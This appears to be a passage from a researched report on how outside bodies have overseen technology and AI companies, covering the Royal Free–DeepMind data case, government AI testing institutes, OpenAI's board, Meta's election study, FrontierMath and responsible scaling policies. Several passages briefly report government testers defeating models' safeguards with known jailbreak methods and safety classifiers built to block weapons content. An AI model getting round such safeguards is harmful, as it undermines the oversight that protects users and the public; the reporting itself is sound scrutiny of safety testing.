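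Other criticism continued in both cases. Sullivan's code did not stop the disinvestment campaign. The settlement with Nestlé nearly split the international coalition against the company. European groups, some of which had joined the boycott only the year before, complained that the Americans had settled on their own. They wanted Nestlé to follow the infant formula marketing code everywhere, but the agreement did not cover western Europe.

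Binding rules followed both campaigns. In 1986 the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and wrote the Sullivan Principles into its sanctions law against South Africa. The law also banned new American investment, which went well beyond Sullivan's code. The voluntary code did not prevent stricter legislation, though it may have delayed it.

Governments were slower to turn the formula code into law. By the end of 1983, only 25 of the World Health Organization's 157 members had national codes, according to McGraw Hill's *Nestle The Infant Formula Controversy*. A 2004 survey found that 27 countries, with more than half the world's population, had put the whole code into law, and another 33 had adopted many of its provisions. Nestlé had fought the code before 1981, but in the 1984 settlement, when it was already bearing the cost of compliance itself, it promised to press governments to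 make every company follow the code.

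## Public bodies: a London hospital's deal with DeepMind and the government testing institutes

Public bodies can offer an AI developer resources that a church or campaign group can't, such as medical records, knowledge of national security and government contracts. In 2015 a London hospital group gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, and the following year DeepMind appointed nine outsiders to scrutinise its health work. Since then the British and American governments have set up institutes that test developers' models, often before release, with the developers' permission. Neither the reviewers nor the institutes had the power to make a developer change anything.

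### An app for kidney injury

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust runs hospitals for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its clinicians approached DeepMind in July 2015, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). They wanted help with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects 13% to 18% of people admitted to hospital and can be fatal. It has few early symptoms, so doctors depend on a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. On a busy ward, hours or days could pass before anyone looked at the result.

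DeepMind built Streams, an app that sent alerts to doctors' and nurses' phones. The alerts came from a standard NHS formula, and the app used no artificial intelligence.

The trust signed its agreement on 30 September 2015 with Google UK, an affiliate of DeepMind, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. In October and November, the trust transferred five years of identifiable records so that DeepMind could test Streams. The records covered people who had come for treatment in those years, not only those with kidney trouble. A New Scientist feature in April 2016 led to wide criticism of the arrangement, and that November DeepMind and the trust replaced the agreement with a clearer contract.

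### The ruling against the hospital

On 3 July 2017 Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017) reported that, among other failings, the trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their records in a test.

The trust had relied on implied consent for direct care, the principle that patients who seek treatment accept that the people treating them will share their records. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health data, told Denham that this principle did not cover testing a new app, because patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used that way.

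Denham could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but did not, according to SecurityWeek. She asked it to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess the risks to privacy and commission an audit. She required nothing of DeepMind, because the law placed responsibility on the data controller, the organisation that decides what happens to the data. The trust was the controller, and DeepMind only processed data on its behalf.

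DeepMind (2017) admitted that it should have publicised the work in 2015 and had done too little to let patients challenge its priorities, but the Royal Free, as the public body, bore the legal consequences. The case also shows why such a partner makes a poor critic. The Royal Free wanted the app, and it could hardly criticise DeepMind for receiving records that the hospital had unlawfully handed over.

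The audit by the law firm Linklaters concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful. In *Data driven innovation and meeting patients’ reasonable expectations about data use*, Caldicott objected to the audit's reasoning. Linklaters had judged confidentiality by the clinician's conscience, while she thought it should be judged by the patient's expectations. Denham closed the case in July 2019, almost four years after the transfer.

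### What DeepMind's reviewers could do

DeepMind cited the nine reviewers as evidence of its good faith and wrote that it had invited them "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The panel dates its announcement to February 2016, two months before the New Scientist feature, but the Science Media Centre says the reviewers were invited in June, two months after the feature. The hospital had already transferred the records by February.

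Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose all nine reviewers. He wrote in the panel's first report that he wanted people who would "yell at us". Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. The members initially worked unpaid, but DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for staff and outside experts and covered the difference when it spent £59,315.

The reviewers had unusually good access. They read unredacted contracts and regulators' letters to DeepMind, and sent security consultants into its data centre. The consultants found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. Usability specialists found that clinicians wearing surgical gloves could not operate the app. The reviewers signed no secrecy agreement, could speak to journalists whenever they liked, and published most of their experts' reports in full. Few of the outside critics in the earlier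 cases were as free to publish.

Despite their access, the reviewers did not seem entirely sure at the briefing for the first report how DeepMind applied AI to health data, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*.

The reviewers also could not enforce their recommendations and had no authority over the hospital. Their lawyers concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and had not broken its contracts or breached confidence. Any fault in the transfer was therefore a matter for the Royal Free, and the panel declined to comment on it. Denham agreed that DeepMind was a processor. Even so, the most detailed public judgement on DeepMind's role came from lawyers paid with DeepMind's money. They did criticise DeepMind for failing to calm fears that Google would combine patients' records with its other data.

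In its second year the panel became somewhat more dependent on DeepMind. The reviewers had found that they could not keep working unpaid, and DeepMind accepted their proposal of a fee of £6,157 a year each. They in turn agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, and DeepMind's head of applied AI kept the final say over new members. These are ordinary terms for a company's advisers, but they would have made it easier to replace a troublesome reviewer with a milder one.

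DeepMind did change some of its conduct. It published its NHS contracts with few redactions, fixed the security weaknesses and set up a group of patients to advise it. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) praised DeepMind's work with patients but noted that the company recruited too few people from poorer and ethnic minority backgrounds. DeepMind also paid participants in shop vouchers, which were least useful to the poorest.

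### The panel's end

The second report, published in June 2018, dwelt on DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, which also owns Google. DeepMind had taken several steps that the law did not require, and the reviewers asked, "could this all be ended?" They urged it to find a way to ensure its public promises would survive a change of leadership or an order from Alphabet. They also asked how it planned to make money, and exactly what it meant by its promise that patient data would "never be connected" to Google's services, since its breast cancer project was going to use Google's cloud.

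Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google and promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data. Research Professional News reported that the review panel would close. According to Medical Device Network, Google announced no plans to replace the panel or keep publishing the NHS contracts.

The hospitals had more power over the move than the reviewers did. Google had to renegotiate the hospitals' contracts, so a hospital could refuse and keep its records out of the new arrangement, whereas the review panel had existed only because DeepMind wanted it. IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018) reported that Yeovil District Hospital was the only one of six that decided not to transfer, because it did not need Streams at the time.

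Few other companies copied the panel either. Hetan Shah, director of the Royal Statistical Society, had urged other companies that handle sensitive data to set up something similar. The reviewers had written twelve principles for any health technology company, covering everything from privacy to reasonable profits, and made "no apology for wishing other companies to lift their standards". But in 2018 they knew of only one comparable body, at Yoti, a digital identity software company that did not compete with DeepMind.

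### New rules for NHS data

The scandal had more influence on the NHS than the panel did. In April 2018 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was making "more systematic changes" after the Royal Free case (Hansard, 2018). One was to apply the European Union's new data protection law, which was coming into force anyway. The other was to write the National Data Guardian's ten data standards into every NHS contract, which is the clearest link between the scandal and a later rule.

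A House of Lords committee had recently demanded "no repeat" of the controversy. It warned that hospitals negotiating individually might undervalue their data or accept poor terms, and asked for a national framework. In its reply, the UK Government accepted that the lessons applied to AI, but pointed out that Streams did not contain any. The following year, it published five principles in *Creating the right framework to realise the benefits for patients* (2019). Hospitals were to be open about their data agreements, and no company could have exclusive access to raw NHS data. Hospital boards were responsible for agreeing fair terms.

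These principles addressed the committee's complaint about piecemeal bargaining, though they do not mention DeepMind. The ban on exclusive deals addressed a different problem, since DeepMind told its reviewers that it did not require exclusivity. NHS England's *A guide to effective NHS data partnerships* (2023) repeated the principles and went further on access. For most research, approved outsiders are supposed to analyse the data on a secure platform, without removing it or seeing who the patients are. When a hospital adopts a tool for treating patients, the guide's lowest-risk option is to keep the data inside the NHS. A company following either route would not get its own copy of 1.6 million identifiable records.

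The NHS therefore tightened its rules, but mainly to correct the hospital's mistakes. It did not require companies to appoint independent reviewers, the one practice in the affair that might have served as a model.

### Governments start testing models

DeepMind's reviewers depended on one company for their budget and existence. A government institute has public money and its own staff, and can continue when a developer loses interest. But until a law requires developers to cooperate, the institute needs their permission to test a model before release.

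Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park. Companies there, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute anything close to pre-release access. Anthropic then let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June.

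The United States created a similar institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two governments' institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, and then OpenAI's o1.

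Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced. The main formal agreements with the two governments came in this order:

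| Date | Developer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | US testing agreements |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | UK memorandum |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | UK memorandum |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | UK memorandum |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | US testing agreements |

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI stayed outside the American arrangement for about 20 months. DeepMind was already working with the British institute, so its absence does not show that it opposed government testing. Meta had backed the plan at Bletchley Park but was not among the five developers with American agreements in May 2026.

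The new agreements cover evaluation before and after release. They also allow developers to provide versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Removing safeguards lets testers see what the underlying model can do. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A new government can therefore change what an institute looks for, just as DeepMind's panel ended because of a change of owner.

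### Britain's memoranda with individual companies

Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are broader than testing agreements and are not legally binding. The Anthropic memorandum covers security research and the use of the company's models in public services. OpenAI's adds investment in data centres, and Google DeepMind's covers scientific research and education. All three provide for work with the AI Security Institute.

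The institute belongs to the government department that negotiated the memoranda. The department's ministers want investment and better public services from the companies whose models the institute tests, so they have a reason to avoid embarrassing those companies. As with Save the Children and the soft-drink companies, the developer would not need to make a threat. A government can also quarrel with a developer over an unrelated matter, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and the developer might then be less willing to share its next model.

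These conflicts of interest differ from those of a private evaluator such as the nonprofit METR. The institute does not need a developer's money, and it can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But officials may have national security reasons to keep a finding secret, even when the developer would not object to publication.

### Publishing bad news

NIST announced the 2024 agreements without publishing their full text, so outsiders could not check whether they let a developer delay or edit a report. Outsiders can only judge by what the institutes have published.

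At first the British institute did not name the companies whose models it tested. In May 2024 it reported that five models from major developers were all highly vulnerable to simple attempts to get around their safeguards. A report without names can warn the public about the whole industry, but it can't help a customer choose between developers, and no single company has to answer for the result.

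That November the American and British institutes named the model they had tested, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a joint report. The American institute reported that publicly known methods had defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most of its tests. Anthropic had given both institutes access voluntarily and promoted itself as a developer that took safety seriously, so the finding was unwelcome. The American institute softened it a little by noting that other companies' systems had shown similar weaknesses.

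Anthropic kept cooperating after the report and signed its memorandum with Britain three months later. This is reasonable evidence that an institute can publish something embarrassing without losing access, but it is only one case, and the criticism also applied to Anthropic's rivals. A finding that one company's model was much more dangerous than the others would be a harder test. The report also appeared about four weeks after the model's release, so although it could inform the public, it came too late to influence decisions to use the model in those first weeks.

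There is some evidence that testing changed developers' conduct. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses its own virtual computer to carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one working day. A developer would want to fix such flaws anyway, because attackers could use them against its customers. Acting on a finding that a model should not go on sale would cost the company far more, and a voluntary agreement does not oblige it to do so.

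### A regulator's powers

The British institute said early on that it was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe. A developer can decline to show it a model, or can release the model before the tests are finished. The European Commission, by contrast, has legal authority under the European Union's AI Act over companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The companies' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

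The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model.

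In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission had published to help developers comply with the EU AI Act. Meta lost a simpler way of demonstrating compliance, but it still had to comply with the Act. By contrast, a developer that declines to sign an agreement with CAISI has no duty under that agreement.

The Act does not require developers to obtain a licence before release, so the Commission may have to act after a model is in use. The Commission also needs people who can find dangerous abilities in a model, or it could miss problems that a skilled institute would find. The voluntary institutes had been building that expertise for more than two years when the Commission's powers began.

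### From voluntary access to rules

Sharing models with governments before release had become common among leading American developers by May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements first, and their competitors may have followed their example. But most of these companies had jointly backed government testing at Bletchley Park nine months before the first American agreements, so the expectation did not start with a single favoured developer. The three that signed in 2026 may also have wanted good relations with a government that buys AI and increasingly treats it as a matter of national security. Customers had little influence, because they cannot learn from a testing agreement how a model performed.

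The European AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, four weeks before Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the United States, so the voluntary agreements could not have led to it. Joint testing probably made the Act easier to apply, because it gave developers practice in opening their models to outsiders and showed that this need not delay a release for long.

Voluntary access may have contributed to the delay in regulating AI in Britain. Before it won the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill. Ministers could point to an institute that was already testing those models. They also wanted American investment and were reluctant to regulate more strictly than the United States, and either of these reasons could have delayed a bill even if the institute had not existed.

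In the United States, voluntary testing agreements outlasted a binding rule rather than delaying one. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived in renegotiated form, and CAISI later extended the arrangement to three more companies. The government therefore kept some access to models, but only from developers that agreed to give it.

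## Funders and academics: OpenAI's 2017 grant, Meta's 2020 election study and the FrontierMath benchmark

Between 2017 and 2024 a foundation, a team of academics and a research institute each made an exclusive arrangement with a technology company that controlled something they needed for their work. A foundation or university has to accept the company's terms or go without, whereas a government that cannot persuade a developer to open its models can eventually pass a law.

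### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money would buy. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and the foundation replied with the larger proposal.

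The foundation wanted to be close to a company that employed some of the best researchers and was trying to build AI capable of transforming society. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. A partner inside OpenAI could encourage safety research there and make the subject more respectable elsewhere. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week.

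Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation hoped that existing relationships would help the two organisations talk productively, and they may have. But it had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which companies led the field, and at least two of those advisers worked for the company it chose. OpenAI staff also reviewed the announcement before publication.

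In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) doubted that OpenAI had given Open Philanthropy a board seat for the money, since OpenAI's founding backers had pledged up to $1 billion. He concluded that the two organisations wanted validation from each other, with Open Philanthropy vouching for OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so other funders and researchers could easily have read it as a sign that Open Philanthropy ranked OpenAI above its other grantees. A more ordinary explanation is that young organisations often offer board seats to major donors.

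### What the seat could and could not do

A director can question executives and vote on senior appointments, which DeepMind's health reviewers could not do. Karnofsky could have helped dismiss the chief executive if enough other directors agreed, but he could not block anything on his own. Directors also normally have to keep a company's business confidential.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Defenders of the grant say Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance. Outsiders cannot check this claim because the board's discussions were private, so the case offers little public evidence that OpenAI's conduct improved.

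The grant gave Open Philanthropy little leverage over OpenAI. The foundation generally avoided supplying too much of any organisation's income, and it was comfortable with this grant partly because OpenAI had other sources. Those sources also meant that OpenAI could manage without the foundation. In 2019, while Karnofsky was still a director, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, about 33 times the value of the grant.

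Karnofsky left the board in autumn 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, found no press release from the time. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board that September, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her to replace him. The foundation had announced no right to name a successor. After that, any influence it had through the board depended on whom the other directors would accept.

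### The board dismisses Altman

In October 2023 Toner published an academic paper that praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot's release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confronted her about it. An OpenAI director could therefore criticise the company in public, but at some risk to her position.

On 17 November Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within days, while Toner and another outside director, Tasha McCauley, left the board. The directors had used their strongest power, but they could not keep Altman out because OpenAI could not operate without its staff.

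Later testimony gave some support to the complaint about candour. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO*). She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. If Murati could not rely on what Altman told her about a safety review, an outside director was even less likely to discover the problem.

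State officials later used a legal agreement to secure a board seat for an outsider. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a restructuring that left OpenAI's original non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. California gave the foundation a year to add one director who was not also on the company's board. On 9 September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the housemates mentioned in Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure.

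*OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring, calls this the bare minimum, because just two of the foundation's 11 directors serve only on its board. The other nine can easily outvote them. Still, California made the extra appointment a condition of allowing the restructuring, whereas Open Philanthropy had only its grant and the goodwill of OpenAI's board to rely on.

### Academics inside Meta's election study

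In August 2020 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the following year, announced a study of how its platforms affected the American presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics. They selected 15 others, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Facebook (2020) promised to ask users for informed consent, to document hypotheses and study plans in advance (preregistration), and to make the papers free to read.

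Meta paid for the research, but the academics accepted no money from the company and hired their own public relations firm. They had the final say over the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the wording of the papers. Meta could object on legal or privacy grounds but had no right to approve a paper before publication. Its executives were not supposed to see results until a few weeks before the papers appeared.

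However, the raw data stayed with Meta's own researchers, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched an analysis over a shared screen. Meta also refused to let the academics invent new features and test whether these would reduce polarisation. They could only switch off or rearrange parts of the existing product, so they were mostly limited to asking whether Facebook's current design did harm.

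Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for three years, spending more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducting 41 interviews. In an article for Science, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. He explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

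Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to mention anything the academics had not asked about. One team wanted data on who followed whom but understood that it could not have them. After Science accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible. Meta's side explained that the team had been asking about a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

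Another concerned the order of the papers. Meta recommended finishing the experiments first, and its researchers had told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. Experiments also needed less merging of data and were quicker to analyse, which was a sound practical reason to start with them. The academics agreed. Still, a company can gain from having the results it expects to be more flattering published first, even if every paper is accurate.

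### Three changes to the feed

The first four papers appeared in Science and Nature in July 2023. One found that liberal and conservative users saw largely different sources of political news. The other three reported experiments in which the researchers changed some users' feeds for about three months around the election and compared those users with others whose feeds stayed the same.

| Change to the feed | Main result |
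|---|---|
| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | No measurable change in political attitudes |
| No reshared posts | No reduction in polarisation, and less political knowledge |
| Newest posts first, instead of the algorithm's choice | More untrustworthy content, but no measurable change in attitudes |

The experiments are good evidence that these changes would not have calmed American politics in the last months of 2020. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of using Facebook for years. Wagner thought researchers were least likely to find a fall in polarisation during an election campaign, and that the study would ideally have started almost two years earlier.

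Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to research showing little evidence that its platforms "alone" caused harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious researcher believed social media was the sole cause. The journal Science also objected to Clegg's reading, and Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reported that academics on the project disagreed with it.

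Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected. The academics could delay Meta's interpretation but could not stop Meta from using their names to support it. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed that they were unpaid and had "full operational and intellectual independence". Refusing Meta's money protected the research and also made it more useful to Meta's publicists.

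### Emergency measures during the experiment

In their paper on newest-first feeds, Andy Guess and colleagues reported that Facebook's algorithm showed users 40.9% less untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed did. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a 2024 letter to Science by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, pointed out that the algorithm had changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. The comparison group was therefore using an unusually cautious version of Facebook.

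Using another set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so about 50 of its 90 days came after the vote. Suppose the emergency changes caused the whole fall and had no effect on the chronological feed. If untrustworthy content on that feed is set at 100, the 40.9% gap puts the algorithmic feed at 59.1. Its level without the emergency changes would then have been:

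59.1 / (40/90 + 50/90 × 0.76) ≈ 68

The gap shrinks from 41% to about 32%. This is only an illustration, because Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with repeated misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues counted views of news from poorly rated outlets. But it suggests that the emergency measures could account for a substantial part, but not all, of the algorithm's advantage.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat covers the general problem, but it is less helpful to readers who don't know that the ranking system changed during the experiment, which Bagchi and colleagues say the paper did not report. Science's editors responded to the criticism with an editorial, in which they wrote that the change may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal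 report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Preregistration could not have prevented this. It stops researchers from changing their hypotheses to fit the results, but Meta had not promised to leave its product unchanged. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform could improve its behaviour while academics are studying it and then go back to normal. They do not accuse Meta of doing so, and Meta had an obvious reason to act against false claims about an election.

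The critics also relied on data that Meta shared with them under an agreement, although Meta did not oversee or review their study. When they wrote, Facebook had not updated that dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat the check for a later election.

### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures progress in AI, introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models, and this one contained hundreds of original questions from more than 60 mathematicians. A benchmark loses much of its value if developers can train a model on the answers, so Epoch told contributors to keep their questions confidential and not to discuss them by email.

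On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It gave the full terms the following month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a separate test.

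Many contributors had not known that an AI company was involved. Epoch had told some that a laboratory was paying, without naming it. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without OpenAI's permission. Epoch requested permission before the November launch but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. By Epoch's own account, however, the contract did not stop it from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch was responsible for leaving them uninformed.

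OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, though only verbally, and its staff denied using them to guide o3's development. No evidence has emerged that o3's score was false. The concern was partly about fairness, because a developer can learn from a hard test without training on it, by testing several versions of a model and continuing with the best one. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it could not show the questions to OpenAI's rivals without OpenAI's written permission.

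The terms also affected whether the mathematicians wanted to take part. Someone might help an independent institute measure AI but refuse to help a developer improve it. Contributors could not make that choice without knowing who would receive their work.

### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI contacted contributors individually and promised to tell future ones about industry funding and data access before they started. It now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Its *Support us* page lists major donors and contracts, including paid work for Google DeepMind and xAI. Readers of an Epoch report on one of these companies can at least check whether the company has been a customer.

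The list also gives reason to doubt that OpenAI was Epoch's only possible source of money. Epoch's largest supporter by far is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has given it about $48 million since 2022. However, most of that arrived after the FrontierMath affair, and a general grant may not cover an expensive new project. Epoch had approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI.

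Epoch AI took a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, for a later benchmark of unsolved problems. Developers pay to use the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* commits the institute to granting access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". OpenAI bought access in 2026, but its competitors should be able to buy it on the same terms.

The old benchmark also had errors in 42% of its 350 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026. Keeping the problems secret made them harder to train on but left few people able to check them. By September 2026 models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, so it no longer separates the strongest ones very well. The arrangement behind it is still relevant to any new test that a developer pays for.

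### Dependence without a salary

Unlike Save the Children, which depended on soft-drink companies for money, Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI, and the academics took no money from Meta. Their difficulties came from relying on the companies for information. Karnofsky and Toner needed OpenAI's executives to tell the board what was happening, and the academics needed Meta's staff to retrieve the data. Epoch did take OpenAI's money, but OpenAI's ownership of the benchmark questions was the longer-lasting problem.

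*Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* explains why this problem is particularly serious for social media. Academics who distrust a tobacco or food company can often produce their own data, but a platform alone controls the records of what its users saw. Outsiders can test a released AI model themselves, but they need the developer's permission to see training records or an unreleased version. This is also why the terms developers give the evaluator METR matter.

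The academics depended on Meta for access, but this did not make them write what Meta wanted. Some were longstanding critics of the company, and Wagner found their conclusions trustworthy. Meta influenced the research beforehand by deciding which questions to allow and which data to offer, and afterwards through its publicity. Checking only whether the academics were free to publish would miss most of this influence.

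Refusing payment can limit who takes part. Wagner pointed out that the academics could afford to work without Meta's money because they had resources at their universities. Researchers in poorer countries often lack those resources, and Facebook may have larger effects on elections there. If critics have to work unpaid to be credible, companies will mostly hear from those at rich institutions.

### What rivals and other researchers adopted

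None of the three arrangements became an industry standard. Anthropic later gave a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the right to elect some of its directors. This gives outsiders more durable influence than one donor's board seat, but there is no good evidence that Anthropic took the idea from Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and could have drawn their own lessons from its board.

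Other social media companies did not follow Meta, which had described the project as the first of its kind by any technology company. Bagchi and colleagues observed in a 2024 letter that X and Reddit had become less open to researchers over the previous two years. Competitors had little reason to copy a study that cost Meta a great deal and still left it arguing with the journal that published the results.

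In November 2025 Tucker, who had helped to lead Meta's 2020 election study, and his colleague Jenny Allen wrote about experiments that researchers can run without a platform's cooperation. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that such cooperation is rare. Their article discussed a study of X users in which reordering the posts in people's feeds changed how they felt about the opposing party. The platform and the method both differed from Meta's, so the result does not overturn the Meta study's 2023 findings, but it shows that researchers can now test some effects of a feed without asking its owner.

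The Digital Services Act, which the European Union adopted in 2022, offers another route by requiring the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data. Legislators passed it before the first Meta papers appeared, so those results could not have prompted it. Wagner still thought the project could help regulators write better rules, because it had revealed which data a platform holds and which data its staff hesitate to share. He also wanted legal protection for company researchers who volunteer information, since outsiders cannot request a dataset they do not know exists.

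## METR, Anthropic and the spread of frontier safety policies

In 2023 METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed that developers publish in advance what they would do if their models became dangerous. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, and California, New York and the European Union had put the idea into laws or official guidance. No practice from the earlier AI partnerships spread nearly as far.

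METR started as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, its post introducing what it called responsible scaling policies appeared on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy.

The idea came partly from within Anthropic's circle. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director whose wife co-founded Anthropic, worked with METR to develop and pitch it in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and later led the rewriting of its policy. But METR offers help to any leading developer considering a policy, and links to example drafts, on its page *Published company policies*. It adds that listing a company's policy is not an endorsement.

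### A threshold and the safeguards it triggers

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from if-then commitments. If a model had a certain dangerous ability, the company had to put certain safeguards in place before releasing it, and in some cases before developing it further.

One threshold in the version that took effect in May 2025 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic then had to apply a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Some governed how people used the model. Classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, had to block dangerous material, and Anthropic paid outsiders who found ways around them. Others protected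 the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Anthropic had promised to hold back any model that reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready and, if necessary, to stop developing it.

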